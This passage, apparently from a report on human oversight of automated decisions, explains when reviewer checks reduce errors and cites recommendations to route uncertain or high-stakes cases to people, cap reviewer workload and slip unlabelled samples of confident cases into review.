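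Reviewers also have to be more accurate than the model on the cases they receive. The car lender's underwriters were not more accurate on complex loans. If reviewers get 75 percent of the 200 cases right, total errors fall from 100 to 66, but if they get only 55 percent right, total errors rise to 106.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that people review decisions that are unusual, irreversible or likely to have serious effects, as well as those the model is uncertain about. It also recommends limiting each reviewer's workload. If reviewers reach the limit, the organisation should slow the system down or add staff. The organisation should also give reviewers a random sample of the cases the model is confident about, mixed in with the others and not labelled. Otherwise nobody will find the 16 errors in the 800 confident cases, or notice if the number rises to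 60.
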